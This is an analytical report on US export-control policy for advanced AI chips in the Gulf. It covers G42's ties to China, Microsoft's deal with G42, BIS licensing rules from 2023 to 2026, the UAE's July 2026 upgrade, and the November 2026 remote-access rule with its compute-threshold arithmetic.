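On 3 January 2024, five weeks after the article, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) sent a letter asking the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List. Mike Gallagher, the committee's Republican chairman, wanted a detailed explanation by 2 February if Commerce decided against listing any of them. The committee claimed that G42 worked extensively with China's military and intelligence services, and that American hardware and software sold to the company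 was "at significant risk for diversion" to its affiliates in China.

Much of the letter's case rests on "documents reviewed by the Committee", which the letter did not include. The rest relies largely on press reports, including the *New York Times* article and The Wire China's findings about Pegasus. The letter therefore adds less independent support to those reports than its official status might suggest. Its warning about diversion was a prediction, and it gave no example of diversion occurring.

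G42 categorically denied the allegations. In a statement quoted in AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024), it called partnerships with Chinese companies "standard practice" for a global technology business. It added that since 2022 its strategy had been to align fully with its American partners and not to engage with Chinese companies in advanced technologies. But G42's fund bought its shares in ByteDance, one of China's leading AI developers, around the start of 2023. That purchase is hard to reconcile with the stated strategy, though G42 may not have counted a financial stake as engagement.

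### What G42 gave up, and who got it

In December 2023, before Gallagher wrote, Xiao told the *Financial Times* that G42 would cut its ties with Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," he said, in remarks that Fortune (2023) also carried. G42 was still promising to remove Huawei's equipment in April 2024, as part of the Microsoft deal.

G42 next sold its Chinese shareholdings. In February 2024, 42XFund said that it had "divested from all its investments in China", according to the Financial Times' *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*. Two people with knowledge of the sales said they included the ByteDance shares. The same week, Xiao told Bloomberg that G42 no longer needed a physical presence in China (*Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence*, 2024). Gallagher said he was glad that G42 was pulling back from China.

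None of these statements named a buyer. In July, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that a newer Abu Dhabi investment firm, Lunate, had taken over management of 42XFund, which still had stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. Lunate declined to comment. It belonged to IHC, so like G42 it was part of Tahnoon's holdings.

So G42 could truthfully say that it had divested, even though its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, still controlled the investments. It is unclear whether this broke a promise. Bloomberg described a secret 2023 agreement in which G42 agreed to turn away from Beijing, but the terms covering its Chinese assets are not public. If the agreement required only that G42 itself hold no Chinese shares, G42 kept it. But Tahnoon's group did not give up its financial interest in Chinese technology, as some American officials had wanted. Some at the Pentagon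 already doubted that G42 would separate from China completely.

### Microsoft's money and its terms

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) reported that Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had helped broker the deal and that much of the money would return to Microsoft as payment for Azure. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, later called the partnership a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei.

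Microsoft (2024) said that an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" governed the security side of its deal with G42. Despite the name, the agreement was between the two companies. They drew it up in consultation with the US and UAE governments and gave assurances to each, but the governments had no direct agreement about the technology.

Microsoft did not publish the terms of its agreement with G42, but its executives described some of them in Reuters' *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). G42 had to check who was using Microsoft's technology, stop Chinese firms from training AI models with it, and comply with US rules as they changed. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, which would let it pursue G42's assets in many countries without relying on Emirati courts.

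These are real sanctions, but they leave enforcement to Microsoft. Microsoft owns part of G42, sits on its board and sells it cloud services, so it has commercial reasons to overlook a minor breach. It also has a strong reason to avoid a scandal that could make it lose export licences, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive would be stronger.

A second phase could involve exporting model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how an AI system responds. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Smith said that nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was running, and that Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate area of a data centre for the chips and weights. He expected the government to eventually turn what it worked out for this deal into rules for everyone. The AI Diffusion Rule was an attempt to write such rules.

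Congress had little say. In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration had still not given Congress a comprehensive briefing. In July he and John Moolenaar, who had succeeded Gallagher, wrote to the administration to ask for a classified briefing and a formal intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and military (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024). They supported working with companies such as Microsoft to strengthen America's position in AI, and did not oppose the partnership in principle.

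No public version of such an assessment seems to exist, and Commerce did not put G42 on the Entity List. However, an export licence did reflect some of the lawmakers' concerns. BIS approved exports of advanced chips to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE, in September 2024 according to one of the sources for Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The licence required Microsoft to keep out people from D:5 countries, anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China, and anyone on the Entity List. It also barred using the chips to train models for people from those countries. The US government could enforce these conditions itself, unlike the promises in a private contract.

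### The missile report and the CIA officer

The most serious allegation about G42 appeared in October 2025 and concerns events before any of these safeguards. Sevastopulo (2025) reported in the *Financial Times* article *China used Emirati tech to upgrade missiles, Biden spies claimed* that US agencies had obtained intelligence in 2022 about technology that G42 provided to Huawei. The agencies believed China had used the technology to extend the range of air-to-air missiles.

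Six people familiar with the intelligence supported the central claim that technology from G42 had helped upgrade the missiles, but fewer supported the details. Two of the six said that the technology went to Huawei, two said that it included software to optimise the missiles' flight, and two identified the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17. Exactly what G42 was supposed to have shared remained unclear. A few officials were more cautious about the intelligence than their colleagues, and officials disagreed about whether G42 would have known of a military use. The newspaper found no evidence that a transfer would have broken any law.

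G42 called the allegations "false and defamatory" and dismissed as baseless the idea that it leaked technology to Huawei, its own supplier. Huawei said the claim was "entirely untrue". FDD (2025), a Washington think tank generally hawkish on China, still described the report as unconfirmed.

Later retellings have been less careful. *American National Security For Sale*, a 2026 staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, states that intelligence officials had reportedly caught G42 providing "U.S. technology" for China's missiles. Sevastopulo did not say that the technology was American, and if it wasn't, US export controls might not have covered it. Sevastopulo's report did not mention AI chips either. It is evidence, of uncertain strength, that G42 once shared something it should not have, but we can infer little from it about what the company would do with a server.

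In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published an account of how Washington came to accept G42, which the Jerusalem Post summarises in *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. According to that account, the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi under diplomatic cover in 2023 to find out whether G42 could be trusted. He examined its leadership, partnerships and security practices. Over time he became the channel for telling the Emiratis what Washington wanted changed, and G42 made changes. By June 2024 he was flying to Washington with Tahnoon on a private aircraft, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*.

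Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, took the story as vindication. Its *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026) argued that even intrusive surveillance had found nothing beyond normal business, and that G42 got its chips after replacing Chinese equipment with Cisco's. The Jerusalem Post's summary supports a weaker conclusion, that the operation eased American suspicions. The officer is also not an ideal judge of whether G42 passed the test, having coached the company through it.

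### Which risks does a divestment address?

Critics of G42 have worried that it might ship chips to China, leak know-how, serve Chinese customers or one day side with Beijing. Selling shares in Chinese companies addresses some of these concerns much more than others.

Cutting G42's ties to China does almost nothing to stop chips being shipped onward. Its ByteDance stake was a tiny fraction of the company and gave neither side a way to move servers. Closing the offices in China would remove one possible destination, but a company willing to smuggle chips could find another buyer. A better reason to doubt that G42 would smuggle chips is that its whole business plan depends on American supply, which it would risk losing. That is some reassurance, but Megaspeed was also a large cloud company with a valuable relationship with Nvidia, and prosecutors now accuse it of helping to divert servers.

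Replacing Huawei's equipment matters much more for preventing leaks of know-how than selling shares does. A supplier's engineers may need access to the systems they maintain, and hostile network equipment could expose model weights or customers' data. But people can also pass on know-how from memory or in ordinary files. If the missile report is right, the alleged transfer was of that kind, and selling ByteDance shares would not have prevented it.

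Whether G42 serves Chinese customers depends on what its contracts and licences allow. The useful restrictions came with Microsoft's investment, under terms that required G42 to identify users and prohibited training models for Chinese firms. The accounts in Reuters and Axios mention only a ban on training, which may not cover running models that are already trained. The terms also applied only to Microsoft's technology, and the licence to one facility, so they did not cover every computer G42 owned. Divestment removes at most a small financial motive for favouring ByteDance, and Tahnoon's group apparently still has that motive.

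The divestment makes most sense as a signal that G42 is on Washington's side, but handing assets to a sister company is much weaker evidence of commitment than giving them up. Moving onto Azure and replacing Huawei were more convincing, because they would be slow and expensive to undo. However, these steps committed G42 more than the UAE, whose president had visited China shortly before the lawmakers' letter of July 2024 and described AI as an area for closer cooperation.

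Supporters of the deal reply that refusing the UAE American technology would have pushed it towards Beijing. They may well be right, but the same reasoning could justify almost any concession, so it can't be used to determine how many chips are safe to send. If the UAE turned towards Beijing anyway, the United States could cut off new supplies and Microsoft might recover money through the courts, but neither would bring back the chips already in Abu Dhabi.

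The July 2026 exemption tries to address G42's allegiance more directly. Mattone (2026) reported in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that G42 must become an American company within nine months, which would presumably make it easier for US courts to reach. But unless its ownership also changes, its chairman will still be the UAE's national security adviser.

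## How have US licensing rules for the region changed since 2023?

Most companies in the Gulf that want an advanced AI chip still need an American licence, as they did in November 2023. The Biden administration wrote a worldwide quota system, but BIS never enforced it. The Trump administration then made deals with Gulf governments that led, in July 2026, to an exemption for a short list of buyers in the UAE. The approval process for large buyers and the public's access to the terms have changed more than the general rule.

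### Letters to Nvidia and AMD

The first controls on the Gulf came through letters to individual companies rather than a published rule. In such a letter, BIS can require a company to get a licence for a certain product or destination. Nvidia disclosed such a requirement in a filing dated 28 August 2023. It covered "a subset of A100 and H100 products" for certain customers and regions, including some Middle Eastern countries that Nvidia did not name, according to Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries* (2023). AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, received a letter with similar restrictions, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint.

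A Commerce Department spokesperson responded that the administration "has not blocked chip sales to the Middle East", according to Reuters' *U.S. says it has not blocked chip sales to Middle East* (2023). This was narrowly accurate, because a licence requirement does not ban sales and neither company said that BIS had refused it a licence. But a letter of this kind binds only the company that receives it, and no one else could read its terms.

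Little money was at stake. Nvidia had sales of $13.5 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2023, and all countries other than the United States, China and Taiwan accounted for about $1.9 billion (13.9%) of that. The Middle East accounted for an unpublished part of the $1.9 billion.

### The October 2023 rule

Seven weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the public rule that extended the licence requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include the Gulf states. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023. This time BIS published a reason, citing "diversion concerns", meaning that chips sold to these countries might go on to China or Macau.

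BIS took the countries from its existing lists, though, and those lists only loosely fit the purpose. Malaysia and Singapore, which feature in most of the smuggling cases prosecutors have since brought, were not in any of the three groups.

Every buyer in the Gulf now had to apply for a licence, and BIS treated applications differently depending on where the buyer or its parent company was headquartered. If a Saudi hospital group and a subsidiary of a Shenzhen cloud company had each ordered the same server in Riyadh in 2024, both would have needed a licence because the server was going to Saudi Arabia. BIS would have applied a presumption of approval to the hospital group and a presumption of denial to the subsidiary. The presumption of denial also applied to companies headquartered in other arms-embargoed countries, so it would have covered the Dubai office of a Lebanese bank.

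Most buyers outside the listed countries needed no licence, and the headquarters test added a requirement there only for Chinese and other D:5 firms. BIS said it wanted to stop these firms from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to train AI models that they could not train at home. The test covered data centres owned by Chinese companies but did not stop those companies from renting space in data centres owned by others.

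The rule also required exporters to put the chips' control classification on the commercial invoice, so that recipients abroad would know the chips were controlled. A trader in Dubai who receives that invoice and resells the server will find it harder to claim he didn't know.

China and the other places covered by the new rules had supplied about a quarter of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia told investors the rules would make sales there "decline significantly" in the following quarter. Growth elsewhere more than made up for the loss, as Nvidia had expected.

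### Approving the data centre instead of the shipment

Licensing each sale separately works better for small orders than for a data centre that buys chips every few months for years. BIS therefore opened its validated end-user programme to data centres at the end of September 2024. An operator could apply once and, if approved, receive chips from its suppliers without a new licence for each shipment.

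In exchange, the operator had to give BIS and other agencies information about its customers, its physical and computer security and its dealings with countries of concern, and let US officials inspect the site. The programme excluded data centres in arms-embargoed countries, but the Gulf states were eligible. BIS presented it as a way to speed up trustworthy projects while keeping oversight.

This was the first version of the approach that has shaped policy on the Gulf ever since: vetting the company and then allowing the chip exports. Later versions also rely on vetting, but much less has been published about it.

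### The quotas that BIS never enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, though companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. It required a licence for advanced chips sent almost anywhere in the world and for the weights of the most advanced AI models. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, GAO, says the rule was meant "to control the global proliferation" of advanced AI.

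The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could keep buying chips with few limits. China and the other arms-embargoed countries could buy essentially none. All other countries, including the six Gulf monarchies, Israel, India and Switzerland, had quotas. In one respect, this improved the Gulf states' relative position, since Swiss companies would now need licences too.

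Each country in the middle tier could import 790 million TPP of chips from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the quota works out as:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100s

That would have been far too few for what the UAE was planning, but the quota had large exceptions. It did not count orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer, or chips for validated data centres. A company from a middle-tier country, such as G42, could apply for validated status and then install the equivalent of up to 320,000 H100s by the end of 2026. An American cloud company with the equivalent status could put up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. The 50,000 quota therefore mainly limited companies that had not accepted the US government's security requirements, and the rule restricted big Gulf projects less than its reputation suggests.

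On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. President Trump was on his way to the Gulf that week. According to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, BIS objected to the rule's "burdensome" requirements. Commerce called the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said that dropping it would help keep the United States ahead in AI.

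Commerce abandoned the rule in a press release, but the quotas stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In mid-2026 the law firm Miller & Chevalier noted that BIS had still not formally repealed them. In May 2026 GAO decided that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress, though the decision did not put the quotas back into effect. Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion. GAO found that the announcement had changed companies' obligations because officials had orders to treat the rule as if it no longer existed.

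In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft replacement rule that would have required US approval to export AI chips to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official said the discussions had been preliminary.

In practice, buyers in the Gulf again faced the requirements of October 2023. The headquarters test also still applied. When the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed this in May 2026, it allowed companies that had assumed the test no longer applied to keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice", provided they were genuine data centre operators and otherwise complied with the regulations.

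### A deal in May and approvals in November

During a visit to the region in May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to supply chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The UAE's agreement included what would be the largest AI campus outside the United States. According to The Cipher Brief, the White House said the Emiratis had promised "stringent measures to prevent diversion" and limits on who could use the technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the agreement a milestone towards American dominance in AI.

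The deal was much larger than the Diffusion Rule's basic quota. According to a letter from House Democrats published by Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office, it covered 500,000 advanced chips, 100,000 of them for Sheikh Tahnoon's company, G42. The chips were also to be newer and faster than the H100.

None of this changed the regulations. The framework was a political commitment, and each sale still needed a licence from BIS, which was slow to grant one. Two months after the visit, Middle East Eye cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials were holding up the UAE's purchases. The officials feared that China might gain access to the technology and disagreed over whether to sell to G42 directly or only to American companies operating in the Emirates.

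On 19 November 2025, the US Department of Commerce approved the direct sales, announcing that G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". This could mean 35,000 for the two together, but *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported it as 35,000 each, as most people have read it. The unit is also ambiguous because Nvidia's GB300 is a module with two AI processors, so each company's limit might be 35,000 or 70,000 processors. At the lower figure, the approval covered about a third of the 100,000 chips that the May deal reportedly set aside for G42.

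Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about them. The announcement did not specify any of these requirements, which suggests that Commerce had not settled them, or at least was not ready to describe them. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, credited the approvals to "sustained engagement between both governments" (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as a regulatory precedent and as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy".

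There seems to be no public announcement of a later approval on this scale for a Saudi or Qatari buyer. This is only weak evidence that no such approval exists, because the law generally requires BIS to keep licensing information confidential, and the public usually learns of a licence only when the government or the company chooses to disclose it.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from the missile and chemical weapons lists to Country Group A:5. The National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out that the rule is more limited than some press reports suggested, since they gave the impression that the whole country could now buy AI chips and military equipment without licences. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes it as an "entity-specific approval framework", which means that whether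 a buyer needs a licence depends almost entirely on whether it is named on a list.

The rule gives approved buyers licence-free access to AI chips and servers. Separately, it gives them a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers some military items, commercial satellites and equipment for industries such as oil and nuclear power. The Federal Register text distributes these two benefits as follows.

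| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | STA? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None given |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None given |
| MGX | No, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications | No | Not applicable |
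| State-owned companies, government contractors and all others | No | No | Not applicable |

The American companies can use STA for items such as thermal cameras to guard their data centres. Their approval also covers their subsidiaries. The entries for G42 list only G42, G42 Cloud and Core42, and not Khazna, G42's data centre business.

G42's approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If G42 and Core42 have not become "U.S. companies" by then, a term the rule does not define, they must apply to stay on the list. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to be owned mainly by American investors, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed by The Jerusalem Post. Majority American ownership would go further than moving G42's registration to Delaware, but G42 could probably satisfy the wording of the rule without it.

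Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. For STA, BIS says it will consider the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". The Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications alongside Commerce and State, but the rule gives them no part in these decisions.

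Approved buyers still face some restrictions. G42, for example, could not pass a server to a company on the Entity List. BIS's rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, also requires a licence for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. A sale is exempt only if the final recipient and every end user are approved.

That last condition does not apply to intermediaries. A trader in Dubai can buy servers on behalf of G42, and the seller needs no licence as long as G42 is the final user. Before July, BIS would have received an application naming both companies and could have asked questions. Now the seller has to check for itself whether the order is genuine. The Super Micro prosecution shows the risk, because the alleged scheme depended on a real company that ordered servers as if for its own use.

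Licences also let BIS impose conditions. Its 2024 licence for a Microsoft facility in the UAE required the company to keep out people who worked for Chinese organisations, and the November 2025 approvals came with security and reporting terms. The July rule sets no such terms for AI chips. G42 may have accepted some privately, and terms attached to earlier shipments may still apply to those chips. But the regulations do not specify what G42 must do to protect the next shipment, whereas the requirements of the 2024 scheme for data centres were published.

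BIS expects the change to reduce the number of licence applications by about 50 a year across all the goods it covers. The number is small because a single application can cover thousands of chips.

### The case for the rule, and World Liberty Financial

The administration's reasons were mainly about the alliance with the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for US operations, including the war with Iran, its commitment to prevent diversion, and its promise to match its AI spending with investment in AI infrastructure in the United States. In the Federal Register, BIS added that the UAE was America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and that a US export control officer was stationed there to work with local authorities. The rule was also commercially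 attractive because it created "revenue opportunities for U.S. companies", as Freifeld noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, sees another reason for the decision, which she called a "corrupt deal" in the committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). Her argument rests on a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42 and oversees MGX, was behind the secret purchase of 49% of World Liberty Financial in 2025. Warren said President Trump had made $263 million in connection with the investment. She demanded that Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, testify before the committee.

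MGX had a separate connection to World Liberty. It used the company's digital dollar, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. A deal of that size was valuable to World Liberty because the issuer of such a token can earn interest on the real dollars that back it.

The reply to the charge, printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in February, was that "President Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children" and that there were no conflicts of interest. This is a weak answer because the complaint is about who profits from the assets, not who manages them.

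Still, the conflict of interest does not prove there was a bargain. The investment came before the chip deals, and both involved the same sheikh, but Warren has not produced a document or witness connecting the two. The UAE had wanted the chips for years, and two administrations had their own reasons to supply them. Biden's officials helped arrange Microsoft's investment in G42 before any of this money was paid. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, Emirati officials approached the White House directly after the war with Iran began, which would explain the timing of the July rule at least as well as a stake bought the year before.

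The treatment of MGX is harder to explain by the alliance alone. A defence partnership is a good reason to help the UAE's armed forces buy drones, but a less obvious reason to promise favourable treatment to one investment company and not to other state-backed companies. MGX is a large investor in American AI, which may be the full explanation, but BIS made the promise in a single sentence and gave no reason for it.

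The dispute began before the rule. In February 2026, Democrats brought a resolution to the Senate that would have condemned the chip sales to the UAE and called on Trump to reverse them, according to a floor speech published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). After July, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove wrote to Lutnick about the same financial ties.

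### Does the UAE belong in Country Group A:5?

Warren also raised an objection unrelated to World Liberty Financial. In a letter to Lutnick on 5 August 2026, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she wrote that the UAE is the only country in A:5 that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, and that it has not tried to join one. The four regimes are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and goods with military uses. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods and control their own exports of them. The Federal Register's country table supports her point about the UAE's membership, since it marks the UAE under A:5 but under none of the four regimes.

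Emirati officials cited India as a precedent, according to The Jerusalem Post. The United States made India a major defence partner in 2016 and later gave it better trade treatment. But India had joined three of the four multilateral export control regimes by the time the United States moved it into Country Group A:5 in 2018, so the comparison supports Warren's position more than the UAE's.

It is less clear how much membership would matter for AI chips. None of the four regimes has adopted the US chip controls, so joining would not in itself oblige the UAE to block a shipment of H100s to China. But it would be evidence that the UAE has a working system for controlling exports in general and is willing to let other governments scrutinise it. BIS maintains that the UAE already has such a system and calls the country a "regional leader" in this area. Warren calls it a leading hub for illicit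 diversion to the Middle East and China. Both could be right, because a country can have good laws and still handle more cargo than its customs officers can inspect.

Some career officials at Commerce apparently shared her concern. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reported that the administration went ahead despite their warnings, citing three former officials with knowledge of the reports and two other people. The warnings are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the staff had evidence of diversion or were repeating the argument from risk that officials have made since 2023. Warren also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that intercepted communications showed China hoped to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology. If the report is accurate, it is evidence of what China wanted, but it does not show that G42 cooperated.

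Warren overstated the rule when she wrote in her letter that G42 would get licence-free access to AI chips "and other sensitive U.S. technology". G42's entry covers only chips and related computing items. She also asked Lutnick whether Commerce had analysed the risk of Chinese military or intelligence agencies using G42's chips, and whether it planned to admit other countries outside the regimes to A:5.

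## Can Chinese firms rent in the Gulf what they may not buy?

Chinese companies can rent a limited amount of computing power in the Gulf without a US licence. A data centre in Abu Dhabi, for example, may rent them several hundred H100s unless the licence for those chips forbids it. Any larger service has needed a US licence since 19 November 2026. Before then, the regulations set no general limit, and Chinese companies rented heavily in Southeast Asia, but there is much less evidence that they did so in the Gulf.

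### Why renting was lawful

When an engineer in Shenzhen rents a server in Dubai, the engineer sends it a program and gets back the results, but the chip stays in Dubai. This transfers nothing that BIS controls, which is the reasoning behind its 2009 opinion.

BIS treated hosted software similarly, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company could let foreigners use a program on its American server without "exporting" the program, provided they could not download it and received no source code, licence key or controlled technology.

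This was a reasonable answer for ordinary business software, but it suits AI training badly. A company that trains a model on rented chips can take home the finished model, which is what BIS says it is worried about. The 2009 opinion predates the AI chip controls by more than 13 years, and BIS left it in place when it introduced them.

Even so, training AI for certain military or intelligence purposes already required a licence (황 2026, *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*, on the Korean site iNews24). BIS could also restrict remote customers through the conditions of an individual licence, as it did for Microsoft's facility in the UAE.

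The January 2026 policy on selling H200s to China made such a condition standard. Under the terms in the Federal Register, the Chinese recipient must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that this mainly concerns organisations on US prohibited lists or with ties to foreign militaries. A cloud company in Beijing that bought H200s therefore had to screen its remote users, while one in Malaysia could buy better chips without a licence and so faced no such condition.

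In 2025 Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to close this gap by extending export controls to remote access. He said remote access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by November, when BIS issued its own rule.

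### Who has been renting, and where?

The best evidence concerns Southeast Asia. According to 황, the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in data centres there. They leased the computing power from foreign operators. Megaspeed also supplied Chinese companies with computing power from sites in the region, including some in Malaysia.

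Press accounts in January 2026 described Chinese AI companies looking for capacity on Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Nvidia was not due to ship Rubin systems until later that year. The accounts are evidence of demand and make the worry about the Gulf harder to dismiss as pure speculation, but they do not show that any of these companies rented capacity there.

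No Gulf operator seems to have publicly acknowledged a large contract to rent advanced chips to a Chinese company. The closest case is Aramco Digital, which runs DeepSeek's models in its data centres in Dammam, but this may not involve renting at all. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so Aramco can run them for Saudi customers without giving DeepSeek any computing power. Aramco would be supplying computing power if DeepSeek were paying it to serve DeepSeek's own users, or were training new models in Dammam, but there is no public evidence of either.

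Cloud contracts are usually private, so the lack of a known example is weak evidence that Chinese firms aren't renting chips in the Gulf. Still, the looser licensing that probably drew smugglers to Southeast Asia would also have suited Chinese tenants. An operator in Malaysia could rent its chips to anyone, while BIS could ask a Gulf operator about its customers before approving the chips.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

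BIS created a licence requirement for the chips themselves, based on what the data centre does with them. It did not declare that renting out a chip is an export. The new section of the regulations, § 744.24, applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips or servers with "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. Morrison Foerster summarises the main conditions.

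"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The headquarters test determines which customers count, and it covers every D:5 country, so a Gulf operator has to include its Iraqi and Lebanese corporate customers as well as its Chinese ones.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a service between connected buildings, because the rule combines "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Building the chips into a foreign-made machine does not avoid the control either. For many goods, US rules ignore American content below a certain share of a foreign product's value, but this control has no such allowance.

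The control also covers changes of use. Suppose an operator in Riyadh buys 2,000 H100s for Saudi hospitals, loses the contract and offers 1,000 of them to Alibaba. The original seller did nothing wrong if it had no reason to expect this. But the change counts as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs a US licence first.

In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reported an exemption for recommendation systems like those used by online shops and social media companies. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose businesses depend on choosing what to show people next. Its limits could also be hard to enforce, because the chips that pick videos for TikTok can train a language model too. An operator that relies on the exemption needs to know which its customer is doing, but cloud companies generally try not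 to look at what their customers run.

Data centres that were already providing more than 12 million TPP to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Some coverage, including *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), applies the 90 days to pending chip sales. Morrison Foerster says the 90 days apply to existing data centre services, and that shipments already on their way have a separate, conditional allowance of 30 days.

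### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

The threshold equals about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,830). The equivalent number of GB300s depends on whether a chip means one processor or the two-processor module. Nvidia's datasheet for a rack of 72 of these processors gives 1,080 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, excluding the speedup from skipping zeros. That is 15,000 trillion per processor, which is multiplied by 4 to give a TPP of 60,000. Its TPP is only 40,000 on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, but the regulations use the highest result. The module's TPP is therefore 120,000.

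| Unit | TPP | Number needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,830 | 758 |
| One processor in a GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |
| GB300 module (two processors) | 120,000 | 100 |
| GB300 rack (72 processors) | 4,320,000 | 3 |

The November 2025 approval covered 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain. If that meant processors, each company's allocation totals 2.1 billion TPP, which is 175 times the threshold. If it meant modules, each allocation is 350 times the threshold. Either company could therefore exceed the threshold by renting Chinese customers less than 1% of the chips in that approval.

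A cluster of 757 H100s, just under the threshold, is small for a data centre but large enough for an AI developer to do useful work. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The cluster would provide that many chip-hours in about five months. V3 is now two years old, and leading developers use far larger clusters, so a company limited to 757 H100s would struggle to keep up with them.

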